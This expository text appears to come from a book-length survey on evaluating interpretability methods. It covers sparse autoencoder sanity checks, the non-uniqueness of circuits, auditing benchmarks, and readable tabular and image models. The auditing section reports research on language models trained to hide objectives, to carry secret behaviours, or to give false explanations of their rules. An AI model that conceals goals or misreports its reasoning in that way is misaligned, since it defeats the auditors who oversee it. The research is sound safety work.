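Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as seems to be true in real models. Autoencoders of four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, and the best found 43%. An auditor looking for something that happens once in a million requests would need the kind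 of rare feature that these autoencoders missed.

### Running the method on something random

An explanation's score means little unless we know what a worthless explanation would score. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to heat maps by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random ones. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could hardly have been showing what the networks had learned.

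Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model then described each feature. To score a description, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which some words were marked, and asked whether the marked words had activated the feature.

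In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Features could still fail the test, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random copies may well have been correct. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that means "this word is present". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but not in the random copies. The standard scores didn't show this difference, though they separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. That variation is a reason to run the check on the model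 in question rather than rely on someone else's result.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder. An autoencoder has one set of weights that decides which features are active and another that stores a direction for each feature, meaning the pattern of activations that the feature stands for. The researchers fixed one set or the other at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. They then compared these handicapped autoencoders with fully trained ones:

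| Measure | Fully trained | Fixed at or near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about something without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is a causal test, so even a successful edit doesn't prove that the model itself uses the edited feature. "Random" is slightly too strong a word for the autoencoders whose directions could move. Their directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, where 1 means identical. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, which leaves some room for learning.

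Other null baselines are even easier to run. *StefanHex's Shortform* compares autoencoders with ordinary clustering, which sorts activations into groups. If clustering reconstructs activations about as well, good reconstruction is weak evidence for superposition. These checks can show that a score fails to distinguish real features from accidental ones, but they can't show that a given feature is an accident. A claim supported only by such scores needs better evidence.

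### Looking for a second explanation

When an explanation passes every test so far, different explanations may pass too. In the warning-light network, neuron A could stand for "how many sensors are hot" or for "at least one sensor is hot". Suppose the light comes on whenever the output is at least one half. Then both readings correctly predict whether the light comes on in all four cases, and also when a judge copies activations of A or B from one case to another.

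Méloux and colleagues counted the rival explanations for one small network, which they trained to do the same job as the warning light. It had two layers of three neurons each between input and output, so they could try every possible circuit. They tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether it still gave all the right answers, and 85 circuits passed. For each of these, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logical steps, such as "both inputs are on", that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

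They also started with two different algorithms for the task and looked for places in the network where each algorithm's steps could be happening. Both algorithms fitted perfectly under activation swaps, in a combined total of 159 ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

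These counts probably overstate the practical problem, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection that hardly matters. The networks are also tiny, and nobody can run such a count on a language model. But the conflicting statements Mahale got from circuits in GPT-2 small suggest that larger networks have the problem too.

Some philosophers of science would say that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations agree on everything that matters for the user's purpose, the user can choose either. A judge should therefore ask a second team to find a rival explanation that passes the same tests, and then look for an input on which the two disagree. In the warning light example, the explanations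 disagreed on the half-warm readings.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who has read a good explanation of a model should be able to predict what the model will do on an input they haven't seen. To test this, evaluators give the explanation to one group but not another and compare how often each group predicts correctly. The groups can be made up of people or AI models. Using AI models is cheaper, but a good result with them doesn't show that a person would understand the explanation.

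Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a large test of this kind from odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, a user asked the language model Gemma 3 to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random fraction by the first input, rounded down and added the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the input names rather than the arithmetic.

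The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the answer. The correct answer was "yes" if an edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability of a "yes", either unaided or with one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, that translate activations into words.

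None of the tools improved the predictor's results. This held for both models under study, and also when models from OpenAI or Google made the predictions. An overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help either. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for a statement that the feature caused the behaviour, they found one for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

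Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't cover ablation and similar methods. Also, nobody knows how high a perfect tool could have scored, since some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

Prediction tests can also overrate an explanation, because a skilled reader may predict correctly from the input alone. This is why the comparison group matters. The results also depend on how capable the reader is. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker AI models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

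A further complication is that a model may simply tell the auditor what it is doing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small language model to follow secret rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from ten listed facts, of which the rule uses between one and four. Some copies learned to state their real rule when asked, some learned to state a false one and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict 90 more. Its accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

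| Extra information | Model not trained to explain | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact in the input contributed to the answer. It was the only tool in the table that helped consistently, though asking the model worked slightly better when the model was truthful. Relevance patching also revealed more than the gain in accuracy suggests. For the models not trained to explain themselves, it raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but the agent still struggled to work out the exact cut-offs in the rule.

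Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve an auditor's predictions of a model's answers. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already has. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), the limit is √0.0025, or five percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could have learned by asking the model, I and the gain are both zero.

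### Finding a planted behaviour

Nobody knows the true explanation of a naturally trained model, so researchers sometimes train a known property into a model and test whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to do whatever would earn a high score from a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders.

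That result was encouraging, but it came from one model, and human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test repeatable with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. An AI agent questioned each model with various tools, then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any was right.

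The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only talk to the model under investigation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside that model. It used another AI model to write many text openings, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

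Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in individual cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only talk to the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that only prompted the model.

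Some of these failures are due to the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards. In two-thirds of its attempts, it never used the option to have the target continue plain text. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools. Allowing ten guesses, however, makes the results look better than they would be in practice, because an auditor who made ten accusations against a real product would usually be wrong at least nine times.

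Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train models to have each of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given habit about equally often. Even so, tools that easily found a habit in one version could do poorly on another. Habits were often harder to find when they were mixed into a model's original training than when they were added at the end, which is the usual but less realistic practice.

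Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because late, narrow training tends to leave traces of the planted topic in the model's activations even in conversations about something else, so an auditor can look for unrelated ideas there. But Gemma misread the code because of two words in the prompt, and nothing in its activations was out of place.

Planting can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the training had damaged them. Their scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which undid much of the damage. The logit lens, a tool that lists the words a model's intermediate activations point towards,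 improved most on the models that had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it means some of the poor results in *Pando* could reflect damaged models as well as weak tools.

A fair test of this kind needs several ways of planting the behaviour, a check that the model otherwise works normally, and some models with nothing planted in them, so that false alarms count against the auditor. The auditor must also have no way to see the answer. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes unusually careful safeguards against this. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only send patient data to a model and read the predictions. The researchers made sure that flawed and clean models replied in exactly the same form, recorded every query, and read each one in which the auditor had tried to inspect the testing tool.

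### Beating a simpler tool

An explanation can be true and still use more resources than an easy task requires. For example, researchers can find a concept in a language model's activations with a linear probe, a well-known method that takes little compute. The probe is a linear model trained on labelled examples to decide from the activations whether, say, a headline came from a front page.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that used sparse autoencoder features with probes that used raw activations, on 113 such tasks. With that many tasks, the autoencoder probes were bound to do better on some by luck, and reporting only those would have been misleading. So the researchers imagined someone who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on practice data and then uses it on new data. They asked whether this person would get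 better results if autoencoder probes were also an option.

On average, the person would do slightly worse. With plenty of training data, the autoencoder probe looked best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but choosing it didn't improve results on new data. Autoencoders also gave no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, where the researchers had expected them to do better. When the new data was of a different kind from the training data, such as text in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. Autoencoders did expose faulty datasets, but simple methods exposed the same faults.

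A probe, however, needs labelled examples, so it can only find what someone already knows to look for, whereas an autoencoder might find something unexpected. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders could still prove useful for other tasks. There is less evidence on discovery. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which another tool for turning activations into text had suggested why a model was misbehaving. In one, the model answered an English question in Russian, and the tool led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. But guessing a cause is easier than confirming it, and a tool that picked the right guess from a long list would still save an investigator time.

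### Matching the tests to the criteria

The seven criteria for a good explanation call for different tests, and each result needs its own comparison:

| Criterion | Test | What to compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Change the named part and check the predicted effect | The same change to other parts, and the same method on a random network |
| Coverage | Replace the model with its explained part, and plant rare behaviours | The full model, in training compute as well as loss |
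| Human understanding | Ask people to predict the model's output on new inputs | People who see the same inputs without the explanation |
| Performance | Run the readable model on its ordinary task | The best opaque model trained with the same data and compute |
| Generality | Repeat the causal and prediction tests on new kinds of input | The scores on the original inputs |
| Stability | Ask a second team for an explanation that passes the same tests | The first team's explanation |
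| Usefulness | Do the real task, or search for a planted behaviour | The same person or AI agent with the simplest tool available |

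## Judging interpretable models for tables and records

A readable model is most likely to pass these tests when its input is a table. Each row might be a patient or a loan application, and each column, such as age or number of missed payments, already means something to the people who will read the model. Banks, hospitals and courts keep many of their records in tables, and they make many of the decisions that people want explained.

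### Why Rudin would replace black boxes rather than explain them

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) made the best-known case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. She uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation agreed with the black box on every input, a bank could use the imitation instead. If the bank still needs the black box, the imitation must be wrong on some inputs. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and its readers don't know which cases those are.

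An imitation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model can't fully reproduce how such a tool uses age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, race can help the linear model predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

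Her argument works against explanations that imitate a model, but not all explanations do. "We refused the loan because we recorded your income as £14,000" can be exactly true of one decision without reproducing the rest of the model. "More debt never lowers the predicted risk" can be true for every input. The argument shows only that if no readable model could replace a given model, no readable account of it can be both complete and always correct.

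That leaves the question of whether a readable replacement exists. Rudin's reason for optimism is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model *f* of a given kind that predicts almost as well as the best one:

loss(*f*) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

Here ε is a small allowance, which is unavoidable because data is limited. If a model classifies about 67% of 1,000 test cases correctly, chance typically moves that figure by about 1.5 percentage points, since √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015. Rudin argues that when a large and varied set of models is about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. She suspects such sets are common, since very different algorithms often score about the same on the same table.

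The argument gives people a good reason to look for a simple model, but it shows only that one probably exists. To be sure for a particular dataset, they have to find one. The argument also implies that two readable models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about one applicant, so the bank's choice between them may decide who gets the loan. Rudin sees this as freedom for experts to choose the model that makes most sense to them, though the applicant might reasonably ask why they chose that one.

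### Rule lists and the comparison with COMPAS

A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. A rule list is a simpler version in which the computer works down the page and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin gives one that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

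1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time without reconsidering the whole model, so they can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS rules out large groups of lists mathematically, without trying each one, and found the best possible list for the Florida data in less than a minute.

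Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions on these records, although COMPAS can require more than 130 pieces of information. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found much the same in 2018 with a model that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. The long questionnaire also leaves room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

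This is strong evidence that the extra complexity of COMPAS doesn't make it more accurate. It is much weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it, so the defendant's problem is secrecy. A tie at about two-thirds correct also suggests that these records contain little information about who will be arrested, in which case a more complicated model could add little accuracy.

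Being able to read the list is clearly useful, though, because anyone can see that the first rule predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence, and can object to a court using it.

### Point scores

Doctors have long used scores that they can add up in their heads. One of these, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure while an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the patient's brain activity. Aaron Struck and colleagues published it in 2017, based on more than 5,000 recordings. In slightly simplified terms, it works like this:

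| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| Certain patterns confined to one side of the brain, or independent on each side | 1 |
| Extra features superimposed on a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Very brief runs of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total gives the risk through the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

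A patient with a previous seizure and isolated discharges has two points, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If the EEG also shows brief rhythmic runs, the total rises to four and the risk to 73%. With no points the risk is 5%. A doctor can see how much the brief runs contributed, and can recalculate the risk without them if a colleague disagrees that they are present.

Training an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights, the obvious way to get whole-number scores, can discard useful findings. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.4 would round to 0, 0 and 1, dropping two findings that together mattered more than half as much as the third. RiskSLIM, the program behind 2HELPS2B, searches directly among whole-number scores for the best balance between accuracy and the number of findings. Rudin describes a collaborator on another medical score who spent months adding, removing and rounding by hand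 before using RiskSLIM.

### Additive models and the asthma finding

A point score gives the same number of points to everyone who has a finding. A generalised additive model is more flexible because it draws a curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The constant b is the starting point, and fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the curves' values can sensibly be added. For a probability *p*, g(*p*) is usually the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

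Suppose a lender's model has b = −2.0. An applicant's income adds 0.8, two missed payments add 1.1 and a long-standing account subtracts 0.3, for a total of −0.4. The default risk is therefore 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%. Without the 1.1 for missed payments, the total would be −1.5 and the risk 18%. The lender can give missed payments as the main reason for refusal, and this explanation is faithful because the model used the same 1.1 to compute the risk.

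The most widely used modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. It learns by going through the inputs one at a time, fitting a very small decision tree on each to the remaining error, and repeating the cycle many times (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*). All the small trees for one input add up to its curve. The EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, so that a high temperature, for example, can matter more in older patients. People can view these terms as heat maps.

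In the most famous use of such a model, researchers in the 1990s wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A neural network scored 0.86 and a linear model 0.77. But a program that learned rules from the same data had found that asthma predicted a lower risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to choose whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they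 chose the linear model.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 inputs for each. The version that included pairs of inputs scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for a linear model. The asthma effect was visible in the model, as were similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor could delete or redraw those terms, whereas deleting the asthma column from a neural network's data might not remove the effect, because the network could infer asthma from other columns.

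The additive model therefore lost no accuracy in this comparison and exposed a dangerous pattern. But the researchers already knew about asthma, and doctors recognised the effect as wrong because they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The case doesn't show how often readers would notice a misleading curve for an input they knew less about.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. She argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, but they see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even on fixed benchmark datasets.

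Interpretable models for tables are usually compared with boosted trees. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build these from hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and add up their outputs. Early comparisons supported Rudin's view. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce one from the documentation of the EBM software. The EBM and XGBoost were within 0.001 AUC of each other at predicting income and detecting card fraud, and on heart disease the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. However, three datasets are very few, and a plain linear model scored 0.895 on heart disease.

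A larger comparison finds a gap. To build the benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) present in *TabArena*, researchers examined 1,053 datasets and kept only the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in the autumn of 2026. It also reports how far each model's error is from that of the best model on each dataset. The last two columns below convert these figures into more familiar terms, and the final one is approximate because it starts from an average:

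| Model | Elo | Expected to beat the EBM | Error, if the best model's is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 105 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 121 |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 70% | 120 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 65% | 122 |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 126 |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 151 |

Boosted trees usually beat the EBM, but not by much. The EBM's error is about 4% higher than LightGBM's in relative terms, and the EBM should beat LightGBM on roughly three datasets in ten, which is often enough to make it worth trying.

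The larger gap is with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, they use the rows with known answers to predict the rest, without further training. Neural networks now have an advantage on tables, though in 2021 Rudin and colleagues could still write that they generally had none. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical gain over boosted trees of two to four percentage points of accuracy, and the best foundation models on the 2026 leaderboard are far ahead of both boosted trees and the EBM.

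The gap also depends on the task. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity such as a price, CatBoost and LightGBM both rate above 1,500 and the EBM below 1,200. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern when they tested their own additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked 7th of 32 models at classification but 11th of 29 at regression.

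On small tables, an EBM can outperform XGBoost. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten columns. The EBM's average rank was 2.26, better than XGBoost's 3.30 but behind the 1.63 of TabPFN, a foundation model. The researchers had helped the EBM by using TabPFN to choose four combinations of inputs for it. The EBM is still just as readable, because TabPFN plays no part in its predictions. GAMformer, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) discusses, goes further by using a foundation model to produce all the curves of an additive model in one step.

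Some of the gap may come from training methods that miss good readable models. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained classifiers made of logical operations such as "and" and "or" to match both the correct answers and a neural network's probabilities. Accuracy rose by up to 15% on some of 20 tasks and occasionally exceeded the neural network's. Where accuracy rose, training on the correct answers alone had missed a more accurate readable model.

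Accuracy on unfamiliar data also matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions of the data from training and tested models on those regions. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, perhaps because its smooth curves give reasonable values across a gap. But they had excluded datasets on which both models failed, and filling a gap in the middle of the data is easier than making predictions at a new hospital with different patients.

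So "myth" is too strong for the average dataset in 2026, although it fairly describes the belief that a readable model must always be worse. Rudin also argues that benchmarks leave out the most useful part of the work. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, her team found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better-prepared inputs could change their rankings. A fair test would give the same raw records to two teams, one with readable models and one with black boxes.

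This reply could also make the claim impossible to disprove. Whenever a readable model is less accurate than a black box, someone can say that better inputs or a looser standard of readability would have closed the gap. One of Rudin's own policy proposals avoids this problem. It would require any organisation that introduces a black box for important decisions to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. A hospital or regulator could then see how much accuracy a readable model would lose on a particular task and weigh that against its benefits.

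### How readers can still go wrong

An additive model's curves can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose every past customer of a bank had as many credit cards as accounts. The risk formulas "cards + accounts" and "3 × cards − accounts" would then give identical predictions for all of them, but in the second, having more accounts appears to reduce risk. The formulas disagree only about customers whose numbers of cards and accounts differ. A new customer with one card and no accounts, for example, gets 1 from the first and 3 from the second. Real inputs are rarely identical, but strong correlation causes a weaker form of the same problem.

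An EBM takes its inputs in turn during training, which tends to divide the effect on the prediction among correlated inputs. This makes the curves more stable but doesn't show which input matters in the world. Each curve still describes exactly what the model computes, but treating it as a fact about customers is the same mistake as concluding from the pneumonia model that asthma protects people. An applicant who opens more accounts because of such a curve may not become a safer borrower.

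Curves can also have bends where there are no data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this in a model of footballers and another of concrete strength. They plot the number of training examples behind each curve, which is an easy way to warn readers. Their model is also harder to read because it includes a term for every pair of inputs, so a table with 20 columns would need 20 curves and 190 heat maps. Jia and colleagues note that such terms improve predictions but make a model harder to interpret.

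Long rule lists are also hard to understand. The fortieth rule applies only to people who matched none of the previous 39, so a reader has to know those rules to understand it. Lipton's point that a huge linear model is no longer simulatable applies here. Rudin recommends keeping models small, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. She adds that a large logical model can still give a short reason for each decision. That is enough for an applicant who wants one decision explained, but not for an auditor who has to check the whole model.

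Small models don't guarantee good judgement either. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Those who could see a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because the numbers distracted them. A readable model can therefore pass a test of whether people understand it without being useful to them.

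Readers also need to understand the inputs. The card-fraud data on which the EBM did so well has anonymised columns, so customers can't learn anything from the model's curves, however well drawn. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people how well they understood each column in two datasets. In the medical dataset, people found "hearing (left)" hardest to understand, probably because they didn't know the scale. The researchers then built models from inputs that people understood better. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in one of four comparisons it rose slightly. This is an early result, because the study had only 54 respondents and didn't test whether the new explanations helped anyone, but it suggests that models can use clearer inputs with little loss of accuracy.

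The most serious objection is that meaningful columns may hide the hardest part of the task. The seizure score is easy to add up because a neurologist has already looked at the EEG and decided whether it shows brief rhythmic discharges. Nobody has written down everything that goes into that decision. Rudin would answer that turning raw records into meaningful inputs is part of building a good model, and that experts can check and dispute each finding. That is a good answer when an expert can supply the findings. If a neural network supplied them instead, the sum would be just as easy to read, but the hospital would have to ask how the network had recognised the discharges.

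## Judging image models built on concepts and prototypes

Unlike a table with meaningful columns, a photograph or scan is a list of brightness values. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, has about 150,000 of them, and none means "bone spur" or "black wing". A neural network nearly always has to turn these values into things that people can name or recognise, so an image model's last step can be readable while everything before it is a black box.

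### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained image networks that must score a list of named concepts before giving an answer. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Radiologists had graded the knees and rated ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The first part of the network, *g*, turns an X-ray *x* into a layer of ten concept scores, called the concept bottleneck. The second part, *f*, computes the grade from those scores alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

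Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. They trained each part separately with the radiologists' ratings, trained *g* first and then fitted *f* to its scores, or trained both together by minimising a joint loss:

loss = error in the grade + λ × sum of the errors in the concept scores

The number λ sets how much errors in the concepts count toward the loss. Suppose a simplified model has two concepts and computes the grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs. For one knee, it scores both concepts at 2, so the grade is 2.2. The radiologists rated narrowing at 2 and spurs at 0, and gave the knee a grade of 1. With squared errors, the error in the grade adds 1.2² = 1.44 to the loss, and the error in the spur score adds 4λ.

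If λ is 1, the loss is 5.44 and most of it comes from the spur, so training will lower the spur score. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 1.48, and training could reduce it to 0.08 by keeping the false spur and wrongly scoring narrowing as 0. The model would then get the grade exactly right but both concepts wrong. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knees but 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds.

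The design's main attraction is that people can correct a concept by hand. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, and the grade in the example drops from 2.2 to 1.2. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's concept scores with radiologists' ratings, correcting just two concepts reduced the root mean square error in the grade (a measure of typical error that penalises large mistakes more heavily) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Such a correction shows how the model's grade would change without the spur, but not what would happen to a knee if the spur were removed.

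### Prototype networks

Naming every useful detail of a bird is tedious, and birdwatchers often just point at a picture. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network built on this idea. The network divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch by a list of a few hundred numbers. It also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, each a list of numbers of the same kind. During training, the program replaces every prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can look at it.

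To compare a patch with a prototype, the network takes the difference between each pair of numbers, squares the differences and adds them up to get a squared distance *d*². It then converts distance into similarity:

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph. It then computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each species.

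The network correctly identified a red-bellied woodpecker in one photograph by adding up numbers that included a similarity of 6.5 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.4 between its wing and a stored wing. The explanation "this head looks like that head" therefore describes part of the computation that produced the answer.

### B-cos networks

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changes how each neuron computes its output, so that the network's score for an image is exactly the sum of contributions from the image's pixels. The method uses neither named concepts nor stored examples.

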